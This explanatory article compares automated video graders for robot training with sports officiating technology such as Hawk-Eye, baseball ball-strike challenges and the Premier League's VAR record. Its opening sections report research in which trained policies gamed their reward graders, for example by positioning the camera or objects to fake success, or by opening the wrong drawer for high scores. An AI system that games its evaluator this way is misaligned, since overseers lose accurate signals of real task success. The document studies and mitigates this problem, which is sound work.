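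Three kinds of error recurred across the graders:

- They missed brief events.
- They could not determine an object's state from an incomplete view, for instance whether a part was fully inserted.
- They gave partial credit for appearances, such as a gripper close to a handle that it hadn't pulled.

A grader with an incomplete view lacks evidence, while one that gives credit for appearances has usually misread the evidence it has. Either problem can cause a grader to miss an event, depending on whether the event fell between frames. SOLE-R1 tended to give low scores when an object's state was unclear. This made it harder to exploit, but it also withheld reward for near misses that would have helped the robot learn.

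The training data seems to explain part of SOLE-R1's resistance to exploitation. It included failures that the researchers created by inserting random movements into successful executions. When they removed these failures and kept only successful videos and partly reversed copies, policies exploited the grader much more often.

Schroeder and colleagues report that some policies learned to position the camera or the objects so that the grader would report success. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so the policy partly controls what the video shows. But in the main experiments, GPT-5 and Gemini received only the outside view, so those policies presumably relied on moving the arm and the objects.

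### More successes and more wrong drawers

Measuring true success would have exposed most of those failures. Luo and colleagues found a problem that this measurement can miss, because true success rises at the same time. Their simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, an increase that could be due to chance.

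RoboReward-8B, the grader that had come close to human rewards in Lee and colleagues' experiments, had the same weakness. It gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.95 out of 1, the same as it gave successes. Training on its scores raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

On a real arm, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's record. Success rates were similar, at 17.5% for Robometer and 20.0% for the simulator's record.

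The wrong drawer is in view, so this error comes from misreading the evidence. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to executions that opened the middle one, which confirmed that its handling of the instruction was the problem. It apparently detected that a drawer was opening, but not which drawer the instruction referred to.

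Developers commonly make two checks before trusting such a grader, and Robometer passed both. One is whether task success rises during training, which it did. The other is whether the grader scores successes above failures. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But those made up just 17% of all failures, and successes outscored the rest about 91% of the time, so the overall figure hardly suffered:

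0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91% ≈ 85%

The same easy failures explain why both outcomes became more common. An outcome grows if it outscores those it competes with, so the wrong drawer doesn't have to outscore the right one. In an idealised form of training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour,

new share of an execution ∝ old share × exp(score × optimisation pressure)

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Suppose every execution gets the average score for its outcome, and set the optimisation pressure to 2:

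| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% |

The measured shares after training were about 27% for the right drawer and 25% for the wrong one, close to what this crude calculation gives. Stronger pressure gives more weight to the highest scores. If wrong-object failures get those scores, they eventually displace successes too, and the success rate falls. Luo and colleagues saw this in both runs of one of their other training methods.

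Luo and colleagues also used the rule to make predictions before training, on a task in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly took the place of stacking the right cube, and the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes. In one arrangement, Robometer gave decoy stacks an average of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, so the rule predicted more decoy stacks. After training, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of executions. In the two arrangements where the rule predicted no increase, they fell from 18% to zero. Across both tasks, the rule was right in all nine of the main studies, although two of the nine predictions were made after training.

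The rule can be used to check a grader before training begins. Someone has to label one batch of the starting policy's executions, between 120 and 512 in these studies, and compare the grader's average scores for each outcome. This is far less work than labelling 5,040 executions for a single training run.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated execution, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score the new images. Executions that had opened the wrong drawer now seemed to have achieved nothing, and their average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. When the researchers rendered the frames again without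 moving anything back, the problem remained.

The repair removes from the recording what the grader would misread. It requires a simulator during training, because nobody can rewind a real kitchen after every attempt. It also fixes only the problem of credit for moving the wrong object. A hand that hovers in front of the named object would keep its score, since that object stays where it is.

### Sorting finished executions

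Automated graders do better when choosing among existing executions. Liang and colleagues tested this on 28 tasks whose executions differed in how much the robot had completed. The execution to which GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete one in 85% of cases, compared with 44% for a random choice. The figure was 82% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 75% for both Flora-Rewarder and Jev 1.14.

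The best final scores also work well as a filter, for example to select good executions for training another policy. Fully completed executions made up 47% of the collection, but 100% of the top tenth as scored by Robometer, 93% by RoboReward and 87% by GPT-6.1 Sol. RoboReward did this well even though it was the worst of the specialised graders at detecting setbacks. Filtering only requires final scores in roughly the right order, which a grader can produce even if it misses a slip halfway through.

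Some automated graders give failed executions high scores far more often than others. Liang and colleagues looked at 34 failed executions in which the robot either made the right motion without producing the required effect or violated part of the instruction. The share that scored at least as high as a typical completed execution of the same task was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for Robometer and 72% for VLAC-8B.

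The policies in these recordings had not trained on the graders' scores, so they could not have adapted to the graders' mistakes. The results of filtering also depend on which failures are in the collection. Robometer kept only complete executions here, but if it had filtered the drawer policy's executions, it would probably have kept many in which the robot opened the wrong drawer.

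## How accurate are multi-camera measuring systems in sport, and how do they fail?

The automated graders described so far turn footage directly into a score. In tennis, football and baseball, software instead uses footage from several cameras to calculate where the ball was, then applies a fixed rule, such as that a tennis ball is in if it touches the line. These systems are easier to check than a grader because testers can measure the ball's position another way and compare the results. The best-known supplier is Hawk-Eye, which Sony owns, and tennis has the longest public record of tests.

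### From camera images to a bounce mark

Hawk-Eye's *Electronic Line Calling Technology* describes a system with up to ten cameras around a tennis court. Software finds the centre of the ball in each frame. By the projection rule, a single image shows which line of sight the ball is on, but not how far along it. A second camera provides another line of sight, and the ball is located where the two lines cross, a method called *triangulation*.

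Small errors keep the lines from meeting exactly, so the software has to find the point that fits them best. The result depends heavily on the angle between the cameras. If two cameras are equally far from the ball and each has a typical sideways error *e*, the typical error in the ball's distance from the pair is

depth error ≈ e / (√2 × sin(half the angle between the cameras))

If each camera's sideways error is 2 mm, the depth error is 2 mm when the cameras are 90 degrees apart, 5.5 mm at 30 degrees and 16 mm at 10 degrees.

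Extra cameras average out random errors, but with diminishing returns. At best, going from two cameras to four reduces the error by 29%, and going from eight to ten reduces it by 11%. Machar Reid of Tennis Australia told Connolly (*Order in the court*) that the benefit starts to shrink beyond three or four cameras. The rest help when a player blocks the view. Connolly reports that at least three cameras capture the ball at any moment.

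The software also needs the exact position and direction of each camera. Before a tournament, technicians measure the court's lines, check the surface for undulations with a laser, and place more than 70 balls at measured positions. They use these balls to *calibrate* the cameras, so that their views give consistent positions. This takes hours. Even an error of a hundredth of a degree in a camera's direction shifts its line of sight by 3.5 mm at a distance of 20 m. A calibration error also affects every ball in the same way, so averaging more frames doesn't remove it.

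According to The Conversation's *A Hawk-Eye for detail*, the system measures the ball's position on a map of the court and compares it with the line's position on that map, so an error in either position can also produce a wrong call.

Cameras rarely record the start of a bounce. A ball travelling at 160 km/h moves about 44 cm between frames at 100 frames per second. At 340 frames per second, the rate Connolly quotes for Hawk-Eye's faster cameras, it moves about 13 cm. The software fills these gaps by fitting a smooth curve through the measured positions and extending it to the ground.

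A curve fitted this way can be more accurate than any of the positions it is fitted to. Suppose that, after allowing for gravity, the ball travels in a straight line for ten frames, and each measured position has an independent error of the same typical size. Half a frame after the last position, the fitted line's typical error is 0.63 times that size. With only two frames, it is 1.6 times that size. The method relies on a ball in flight not changing direction suddenly, but a robot's gripper can, so fitting a curve wouldn't reveal a brief slip between frames.

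Shallow shots are harder to measure than steep ones, because a small error in height becomes a larger error along the court:

error along the court = height error / tan(angle of descent)

A height error of 1 mm moves the landing point by 1.7 mm if the ball descends at 30 degrees, and by 5.7 mm at 10 degrees.

The last step is to work out which part of the court the ball touched. According to the International Tennis Federation's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), its rules for approving such systems, the impact lasts less than a hundredth of a second. During that time the ball flattens and slides. Connolly reports that Hawk-Eye calculates the mark from the ball's speed and path, its predicted compression and the playing surface. A lob leaves a wide, rounded mark, and a flat shot leaves a longer one. Reid attributes the system's millimetres of error to having to infer this mark.

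### Testing against a faster camera

ITF's *Line Calling* (2021) describes a December 2004 test of Hawk-Eye in which the ITF used a high-speed camera about 1 cm above the court. The camera took 2,000 pictures per second of an area half a metre across, with a resolution of about 1 mm. The ITF estimated the uncertainty of its own readings at ±0.9 mm. Machines fired balls close to the line at four places on the court, at speeds between 30 and 50 metres per second.

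The ITF approved Hawk-Eye's tennis system in October 2005. Hawk-Eye reports a mean error of 2.6 mm in the tests, which it dates to 2006. Other company figures are 3.6 mm, from Hawk-Eye's website in 2008, and 2.2 mm, which Connolly later quoted. For football's goal-line system, Hawk-Eye's Michaelides reports in *The Millimetre Margin* an accuracy of under 1 mm in FIFA's installation tests. FIFA, football's world governing body, certifies the system, but this figure comes from the company that sells it.

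Under the ITF's 2026 rules, a system earns the top "Gold" rating for accuracy if it meets three conditions for balls landing within 100 mm of the line's outer edge:

- It must make every in-or-out call correctly, with a tolerance of 5 mm.
- Its average error on any one line must not exceed 5 mm.
- No single error may exceed 10 mm.

The first condition includes a tolerance that is easy to overlook. The ITF told Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, that under an earlier version of the rule, a wrong call was acceptable if the ball landed within 5 mm of the edge and the measured position was no more than 10 mm off. A system can therefore pass with "100%" correct calls while getting some of the closest ones wrong.

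The tests also included few balls that landed close to the line. Collins and Evans report in *You cannot be serious!* that the ITF normally used 100 to 120 impacts in a full evaluation, and that only about 10% of them landed within 5 mm of the line's edge.

### From a mean error to a wrong call

How often the system gets a call wrong depends on how close the ball lands to the line, as well as on the mean error of 2.6 mm. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their standard deviation is 1.25 times their mean size, or about 3.3 mm. The system would then call a ball that is truly 1 mm out "in" 38% of the time, because that is how often the error would be more than 1 mm towards the court.

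| True distance from the line's edge | Wrong calls, mean error 2.2 mm | Wrong calls, mean error 2.6 mm | Wrong calls, mean error 3.6 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 36% | 38% | 41% |
| 3 mm | 14% | 18% | 25% |
| 5 mm | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| 10 mm | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

This table assumes that Hawk-Eye's errors are normally distributed. Collins and Evans made a similar calculation in 2008. According to Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis's Ball-Caller?*, the company replied that its errors aren't normally distributed, but didn't publish the actual distribution.

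A rougher estimate doesn't need the bell curve. Suppose that balls land evenly on both sides of the line's edge, and that the size of the error doesn't depend on where they land. Then

share of wrong calls in a band around the edge = mean error / width of the band

This works for any pattern of errors, as long as none is larger than half the band's width. With a mean error of 2.6 mm and no error above 10 mm, the system gets wrong 13% of calls within 10 mm of the edge (2.6/20) and 1.3% of those within 100 mm (2.6/200). If Hawk-Eye's objection is right, the wrong calls could be spread differently within the band, but their total would be the same.

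Hawk-Eye's founder, Paul Hawkins, also said the system had made the right call every time in tests. Under the bell-curve assumption, it should misjudge about a quarter of the balls within 5 mm, so the chance of calling ten such balls correctly would be only about 6%. Perhaps the errors in the tests were smaller than the curve implies, or Hawkins was counting calls within the tolerance as correct.

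The ITF's "Silver" rating requires 80% correct calls within 25 mm of the edge. By the same formula, a system that gets 20% of calls wrong in that 50 mm band has a mean error of about 10 mm, four times Hawk-Eye's. ITF's *PlayReplay Electronic Line Calling system gets real-time silver status* (2026) reports that the system received this rating for live calls on hard courts in February 2026. It may be accurate enough for a club match without line judges, but its close calls deserve much less trust than those from a Gold system.

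### The picture on the screen

When a player challenged a call, spectators saw an animation of the ball landing on or beside the line. Collins and Evans objected that viewers could easily mistake this drawing of a calculation for a recording. Their main example is the 2007 Wimbledon final between Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, in which Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call because it measured the ball as 1 mm in. Federer thought the ball was out, and the umpire seemed to agree. If balls near the edge were equally likely to be in or out, a measurement of 1 mm in with a mean error of 3.6 mm leaves about a 41% chance that the ball was out.

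Hawk-Eye conceded in its own analysis that it couldn't prove the ball was 1 mm in, only that this was likely. It also argued that people are biased in such cases, because a fast ball can touch the line, skid and rise well beyond it, so that it looks out to the naked eye and on a television replay. Collins and Evans accept this as a possible explanation. They add that 1 mm has little meaning on a grass court, where neither the painted edge of the line nor the furry surface of the ball is that sharply defined.

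They wanted broadcasters to show the range of possible error, and suggested replaying the point when confidence in a call is below, say, 99%. If the mean error is 2.6 mm and errors follow a bell curve, points would be replayed when the measured position is within about 7.6 mm of the edge.

*Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (Lippe and Kerschbaumer, 2008) reports that Hawkins dismissed the professors' questions about accuracy as "simply poor journalism", but also said that the company didn't claim to get every call right. The ITF's Stuart Miller agreed that all such devices have some error. He saw the technology as a way to give players the best chance of a correct call, and wasn't convinced that it should also teach the public about uncertainty.

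This is a reasonable answer for the players, because a system with small errors that favour neither side is fairer than a line judge with larger ones, whether or not the graphic shows the errors. But Hawkins has since given an example that supports the critics. In an interview quoted by Wisden, he said that when a ball measures 0 mm in, the tennis graphic moves the mark to 1 mm in so that viewers can see it touch the line. He described this as purely a matter of presentation. The call stays the same, but viewers see a clearer result than the system measured.

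In cricket, by contrast, Hawk-Eye predicts whether a ball that struck the batter's leg would have hit the wicket, and if the prediction is close, the umpire's original decision stands. According to Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*, Collins and Evans later argued that cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly. Hawkins says that cricket adopted this rule to win over umpires who feared being shown to be wrong, and that the system's error is much smaller than the margin the rule allows. Even so, the rule leaves uncertain cases to a person.

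### When the definition matters more than the cameras

Major League Baseball introduced automated ball-strike challenges in 2026. A human umpire still calls each pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can ask for the camera system's ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one each time a challenge fails, according to Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site.

Over the season, players made 10,557 challenges (4.35 per game), and the system overturned 5,686 calls, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers succeeded in 59% of their challenges, batters in 49% and pitchers in 40%. Catchers may do best because they crouch directly behind the plate, though they may also choose their challenges more carefully.

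Players challenge only calls they think are wrong, so the 54% overturn rate is not the umpires' overall error rate. A player who takes more chances may have a lower success rate than one who challenges only obvious mistakes, but get more calls corrected in total. The figure also doesn't measure the system's accuracy, because the league treats the system's ruling as correct. The overturn rate would be much the same if the cameras were a few millimetres off. Testing the cameras would require an independent measurement, such as one from the ITF's high-speed camera.

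Some of the uncertainty comes from defining the strike zone, which runs from 27% to 53.5% of the player's measured height. If someone measures a player 1 cm too tall, the top of the zone rises by 5.4 mm and the bottom by 2.7 mm for every pitch to that player. The choice of where to measure the pitch matters even more. The system uses the middle of the plate, about 22 cm behind the front edge. A pitch descending at 6 degrees drops 2.3 cm over that distance, far more than Hawk-Eye's published error in tennis, so the league's choice of plane can change whether a pitch is in the zone.

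Each challenge takes about 15 to 20 seconds, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* (2026). At the season's average number of challenges per game, that adds 65 to 87 seconds. Systems that make every call themselves are much faster. The ITF expects a Gold system to call a ball out about 0.15 seconds after the bounce, and Michaelides says Hawk-Eye's goal-line signal reaches the referee in under a second.

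In semi-automated offside, cameras track points on the players' bodies, software estimates who was nearer the goal when a teammate played the ball, and an official confirms the result. In FIFA's system at the 2022 World Cup, cameras recorded positions 50 times per second and a sensor in the ball reported 500 times per second. A player running at 8 metres per second moves 16 cm between camera readings and 1.6 cm between ball readings. The software can interpolate between camera readings, but if it times the pass one ball reading too early or too late, the player's measured position is still off by 1.6 cm. If a defender is running the other way at the same speed, the measured gap between them is off by 3.2 cm.

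Error figures for offside systems, including those from the 2026 World Cup, are much harder to find than figures for tennis. A useful test would have to check how accurately a system identifies both the moment of the pass and the edge of the player's body. A sub-millimetre result for a ball crossing a fixed goal line doesn't show that software can locate a running player's shoulder or toe equally well.

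### The goal that seven cameras missed

A system's average error doesn't show how often it fails to make a measurement at all. In June 2020, Aston Villa's goalkeeper, Ørjan Nyland, caught a Sheffield United free kick and carried the ball over his own goal line. Goal-line technology should have sent a signal to the referee's watch, but none came, so the referee, Michael Oliver, didn't award a goal.

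In the Premier League's *MW30 VAR review*, Hawk-Eye explained that seven cameras in the stands covered the goal area, but the goalpost, a defender and Nyland blocked the ball from all of them. The system had passed its checks before the match and was still working. Hawk-Eye apologised and said it had never seen this level of occlusion in more than 9,000 matches.

A goalkeeper holding the ball against his body beside a post can block many of the seven cameras' views at once, so the failures aren't independent. If they were, and each camera was blocked 20% of the time, all seven would be blocked only once in about 78,000 occasions. Counting failures across all 9,000 matches also understates how often they happen in crowded scrambles on the line, because many matches have no such scramble.

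The missing signal made matters worse. The watch stays silent when the ball hasn't crossed the line, and it also stayed silent when the cameras couldn't locate the ball. Oliver therefore couldn't tell from the watch whether evidence was missing or the result was negative, much like the silent log in the software example. A separate warning would have given the officials a reason to look elsewhere.

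The rules gave the officials another source by allowing the video assistant referee, who reviews footage during the match, to check the goal. The organisation responsible for match officials said that this referee chose not to intervene because the officials on the pitch had received no signal and the situation was unique. The match ended 0–0, and CKOM reports that Hawk-Eye acknowledged the ball had crossed the line. In its statement, as the Premier League published it, Hawk-Eye announced no change to the cameras or the signal.

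### Line calling switched off at Wimbledon

In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with live electronic calls. RNZ (2025) reports that the system used more than 450 cameras on 18 courts, or about 25 per court. On 6 July, an operator's mistake left part of Centre Court without electronic calls during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal.

Pavlyuchenkova was one point from leading 5–4 in the first set when Kartal hit a ball clearly beyond the baseline. The system made no call. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play and made a phone call. He then announced that the system hadn't tracked the point and ordered the players to replay it. Kartal won the replayed point and the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the set and the match.

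The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, first said someone had deactivated the system for that point. After investigating further, it said the system had been off on part of the server's side for a whole game and had missed three calls, according to the BBC's *'Human error'*. Helwerth had called two of the three balls out without knowing the system was off. Under the rules, he should have made the third call too, or ordered a replay if he couldn't tell. Pavlyuchenkova says he told her afterwards that he had seen the ball land out.

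The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said the review official and the Hawk-Eye official should have alerted Helwerth. KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech* (2025) reports that she said the technology itself had worked "optimally". The club then removed the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking manually and said the same error couldn't happen again.

That change deals with one cause of missing calls, but operators still have other tasks during play. According to guidance from the LTA, Britain's tennis association, an operator must start tracking before every serve and select the correct service box. The LTA also says that live calling produces no incorrect calls during a match, apart from possible operator error. This treats the system's measurements as correct by definition, although the ITF's tests show that they have errors.

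Two days after Pavlyuchenkova's match, the system made another mistake in Taylor Fritz's match against Karen Khachanov. The organisers blamed the movement of a ball boy or girl. Warner, in *Hawk-Eye complaints at Wimbledon?*, called that year's controversies "human-made", which may be true of their causes. But the call a player receives depends on operators, software and cameras together, and a published error in millimetres covers only part of that process.

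Wimbledon's switch to live calling also made errors harder to discover. Previously, line judges made the calls and players could challenge them using Hawk-Eye. With live calling, there are no challenges or video replays, so a player who disagrees with a close call has no second measurement to consult. People noticed the failure on Centre Court because the ball landed so far out.

The ITF checks live systems by comparing their calls with match video, but it counts a call as incorrect only if it was clearly wrong. A Gold system may miss or clearly misjudge at most one ball per 12 hours of play. With eight hours of play on each of 18 courts, that limit would allow 12 such errors a day.

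## What do extra angles and replays add when people still decide?

Tracking software can determine whether a ball crossed a line, but not whether a tackle deserved a red card. For questions like that, football uses a second official, the video assistant referee (VAR), who watches replays from several cameras during the match and can advise the referee on the pitch to change a decision. The Premier League, England's top division, has used VARs since 2019. Since 2022 a panel has voted on whether the referee and the VAR got each important decision right, so the league has a long record of how people judge with many angles and replays.

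### From the whistle to the monitor

The Premier League (2026) sets out the procedure for video assistant referees (VARs) in a handbook for clubs and officials. VARs check goals, penalties, red cards and cases where the referee may have punished the wrong player. From this season they also check second yellow cards that the referee has shown. The referee's decision stands unless the VAR considers it a "clear and obvious error" based on "the evidence readily available". Before recommending a change, the VAR must also check for an earlier offence in the same attack.

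On matters of fact, such as whether a player was offside or a foul was inside the penalty area, the VAR tells the referee the answer. On matters of judgement, the referee watches the footage on a monitor beside the pitch and makes the final decision, which can differ from both the original call and the VAR's advice. In a 2024/25 match between Chelsea and Bournemouth, the VAR thought David Brooks might have committed violent conduct, which is a red-card offence. The referee, Rob Jones, found no conclusive evidence of that on the monitor but showed Brooks a yellow card for recklessness, as the Premier League (2025) explained.

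The VAR chooses the angles with the help of a replay operator, but under football's international protocol the referee can ask for other angles or speeds. Officials should generally use slow motion only for facts such as the point of contact, and normal speed to judge how forceful a tackle was. This guidance fits the experiments in which slow motion made some referees harsher.

Even so, a referee at the monitor starts with footage that a colleague has picked because it seems to show a mistake. BBC Sport reports that referees rejected the VAR's advice only four times in 2025/26, while 105 decisions changed, including some factual ones that never went to the monitor. Perhaps VARs recommend a review only when the mistake is obvious, or a well-chosen clip persuades referees too easily. In the three cases that season where the panel thought the VAR was wrong to step in, the second look didn't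 prevent the error.

### Where the 82% and 96% come from

The best-known accuracy figures come from Tony Scholes, the league's chief football officer, who said in 2024 that referees got 82% of decisions right "before VAR", compared with 96% so far that season (Premier League, *'VAR getting us more right decisions but fan experience can improve'*).

The 82% is more likely to be the share of decisions that were right before the VAR stepped in than a figure from before 2019, when the panel that produced the figures didn't exist. A later Premier League update supports this reading. It reports on-field accuracy of 89% in the first 11 rounds of 2024/25, up seven points, which implies an earlier figure of 82% when VARs were already in use. For a longer stretch of each season, the Premier League's *'Other leagues in the world look up to our referees'* (2025) reports on-field accuracy of 85% in 2023/24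 and 86% in 2024/25, with 96% after review in both.

Review therefore seems to add 10 to 14 percentage points to accuracy. Referees might not be right 82–86% of the time if the league abolished VARs, though, because officials behave differently when they know someone will check. For example, assistant referees delay raising the flag for a tight offside when an attacker is about to score.

The figures also combine the effects of extra angles, replays, more time and another person's opinion. Sometimes the angle clearly matters. When Manchester United's Patrick Dorgu was sent off against Ipswich after a VAR intervention, the former referee Dermot Gallagher said another angle showed "a really bad challenge", as IW Radio's *Ref Watch* reports. But nobody has measured how often a new angle made the difference, or how often a second official would have corrected the mistake using the referee's view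 alone. Scholes's figures do show that review helps with judgement as well as facts. Of the 57 correct interventions he counted, 24 corrected factual mistakes, so the other 33 concerned judgement.

### Wrong, but not wrong enough

The 96% includes decisions the panel thought were wrong. Panellists vote on whether the referee's decision was correct and, if not, whether the error was clear and obvious. If they decide the error wasn't clear and obvious, the league counts the final outcome as correct.

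The league now publishes every vote, so anyone can recalculate the figure. After two rounds of 2026/27, the Premier League reported 56 incidents, with 84% of decisions correct on the field and 96% after review. The individual votes are in the Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Panel Matchweek 1* (2026) and the Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Match Round 2 decisions* (2026), and they break down like this:

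| Panel's verdict | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Referee was right, and the decision stood | 47 |
| Referee was wrong, and the VAR corrected it | 4 |
| Referee was wrong, but not clearly enough for the VAR to step in | 3 |
| Referee was wrong, and the VAR should have stepped in | 1 |
| Referee was wrong, but the VAR had no power to review it | 1 |

The league's 96% comes from adding the top three rows, which gives 54 of 56. That total includes the three mistakes below the threshold. Subtracting them leaves 51 of 56, or 91%.

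Both percentages depend on how many easy decisions are on the list. The five panellists were unanimous about the referee's decision in 50 of the 56 incidents, many of which were penalty appeals they all thought the referee had rightly turned down. Adding more of these would raise the accuracy without any official getting better, much as easy failures inflated Robometer's scores in the drawer experiment. It wouldn't change the share of mistakes that review corrects, which was four out of nine in these two rounds.

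By the same calculation, review corrected about two-thirds of the mistakes that it could have corrected in the whole of 2025/26 (102 of 153). BBC Sport lists 105 changed decisions, of which three were wrong, so VARs corrected about 102 mistakes. They left 20 that the panel thought they should have corrected and 29 that fell below the threshold, and referees wrongly rejected their advice in two more cases. These totals exclude 12 wrong decisions about second yellow cards, which VARs couldn't review that season.

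The threshold makes some of this inevitable. Suppose a VAR is 70% sure that the referee was wrong to refuse a penalty. Awarding it would be a mistake 30% of the time, and leaving the decision alone would be one 70% of the time. If the league only wanted to minimise errors, and VARs were good at judging how likely they were to be right, VARs should step in whenever they were more than 50% sure.

The league sets a higher bar because it doesn't want VARs to referee the match again, and because it believes this makes their interventions more consistent. Referees may also know something that the VAR doesn't, since they were close to the incident and saw it at full speed. But a high bar also lets some known mistakes stand. In 2025, a referee disallowed a goal by Liverpool's Virgil van Dijk against Manchester City because a teammate in an offside position had supposedly affected the goalkeeper.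 According to City Xtra's *Premier League panel issue key ruling*, the panel thought that the goal should have counted but that the VAR was right not to intervene.

A threshold like this protects the first decision, which in football comes from someone at the scene. A robot grader that approved every execution unless the video clearly showed a failure would have no earlier judgement to protect, and it would approve any false success that the camera missed.

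### Most errors are missed interventions

BBC Sport obtained the panel's judgments for four full seasons, when the league still kept them private. It counted an error when the VAR should have stepped in but didn't, when the VAR stepped in wrongly, or when the referee rejected good advice at the monitor.

| Season | Decisions changed | Missed interventions | Wrong interventions | Advice wrongly rejected | Total errors |
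|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 116 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 38 |
| 2023/24 | 110 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 31 |
| 2024/25 | 108 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| 2025/26 | 105 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 25 |

A season has 380 matches, so errors fell from about one in every 10 matches to one in 21, then rose to one in 15. Missed interventions made up between 71% and 81% of the errors each season. That share rose to 11 out of 13 in the first half of 2025/26, according to the BBC's *VAR errors increase*.

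The rise from 18 errors to 25 may not mean much. With numbers this small, chance alone often produces a swing of seven. Many of the verdicts were also close. In eight of the 20 missed interventions in 2025/26, the panel voted 3–2 that the VAR should have stepped in. If one panellist in the majority had voted differently in each of those cases, the season's total would have been 17. Other 3–2 votes this season went the other way, with the panel deciding that failing to award penalties to Brighton and Brentford was not a clear and obvious error.

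This season, VARs have both missed errors and intervened wrongly. In round 2, the VAR failed to recommend a penalty for Arsenal after Aston Villa's Ian Maatsen caught an opponent's standing leg without touching the ball. All five panellists considered this a clear and obvious error. *EPL* (Babalola, 2026) reports that the panel also thought Liverpool should have had a penalty against Arsenal when a defender pulled back Alexander Isak. *KMI Panel confirms Arsenal should have had penalty vs Hull City* (Critchlow, 2026) describes another unanimous vote that Arsenal should have had a penalty. In September's Manchester derby, a wrong intervention by the VAR decided the match.

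### The panel also watches clips

The Premier League's Key Match Incidents Panel has five members: three former players or coaches, one representative of the league and one of Pro Ref, which runs refereeing. They receive video clips before each meeting, then watch them again together, discuss them and vote. The league and Pro Ref agree on the list of incidents and train the panellists, according to the league.

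Two of the panel's five members represent organisations with an interest in the result, although the league calls the panel independent and former players have a majority. Panellists also hear each other's views before voting, so five matching votes are weaker evidence than five separate judgements would be. They apply the league's own guidance on how much contact to allow, which is reasonable for a panel whose job is to tell referees what the game expects of them. But a change in that guidance can change the number of errors the panel counts, even if officials make the same decisions.

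The main limitation for grading from recordings is that the panel has no ground truth. Its members judge from video clips, so they can't see anything that no camera recorded, whereas the testers who checked Hawk-Eye's tennis system had a high-speed camera beside the line.

Two goals show how this affects the count. In January 2025, Bournemouth scored against Newcastle shortly after Sandro Tonali had tried to keep the ball in play. Replays showed that the ball had already gone out, so the VAR had the goal disallowed. In 2023/24, Newcastle's Joe Willock seemed to keep the ball in before setting up a goal against Arsenal. The league said the available replays didn't show conclusively that the ball had gone out, so the goal stood. If the ball did go out, the referee made a mistake that the panel could not have found.

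Panellists can count a mistake only if they see it in the clips, so the panel's statistics are a poor guide to missing evidence. Most of the errors it counts involve misread evidence or VARs setting too high a threshold for intervening. A low error rate could mean that the cameras show nearly everything that matters, or that nobody notices when they miss something important.

### What VARs overlook in good footage

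The BBC reported the VAR's reasons for several of the missed interventions in 2025/26. In one match, the ball hit Marcos Senesi's arm by accident and he then knocked it away from an attacker on purpose, but the VAR looked only at the first touch. In another match, Malo Gusto raised his boot against Yankuba Minteh's head and shoulder. The VAR thought there was no conclusive proof of contact, but all five panellists thought the contact was clear. Later in the season, Gusto handled the ball, and the VAR wrongly judged that it had hit his arm too high to be an offence.

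A longer look doesn't always help. In August 2025, Fulham's Josh King scored at Chelsea, but the referee disallowed the goal after a review that the BBC's *Fulham and Wolves wronged by VAR* describes as lengthy. Fulham's Rodrigo Muniz had trodden on a defender's foot while turning with the ball near the halfway line. The footage showed the contact, but the panel considered it a normal result of the turn and voted unanimously that the goal should have stood. Someone who searches the build-up to a goal for an offence will probably find some contact, and then has to decide whether it matters.

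In the Manchester derby of September 2026, the officials got one offside question right but overlooked another. Erling Haaland put the ball in the net for Manchester City after an hour, and the assistant referee flagged him offside. Replays showed that a defender's outstretched boot had kept him onside, so the VAR recommended the goal. But Haaland's teammate Enzo Fernandez had been clearly offside and had dived to head the ball just before it reached Haaland. Milton-Bell (2026), in *Refereeing decisions steal the spotlight in contentious Manchester derby*, quotes the league's explanation during the match that Fernandez "didn't play the ball".

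That was true, but under the league's handbook a player in an offside position also commits an offence by clearly attempting to play a nearby ball, if this affects an opponent. Fernandez's dive seemed to distract the defender Lisandro Martinez, leaving Haaland free. The panel voted unanimously that the VAR was wrong to award the goal, according to the league's ruling as quoted in *Premier League Manchester Derby Offside Error* (Mitchell, 2026).

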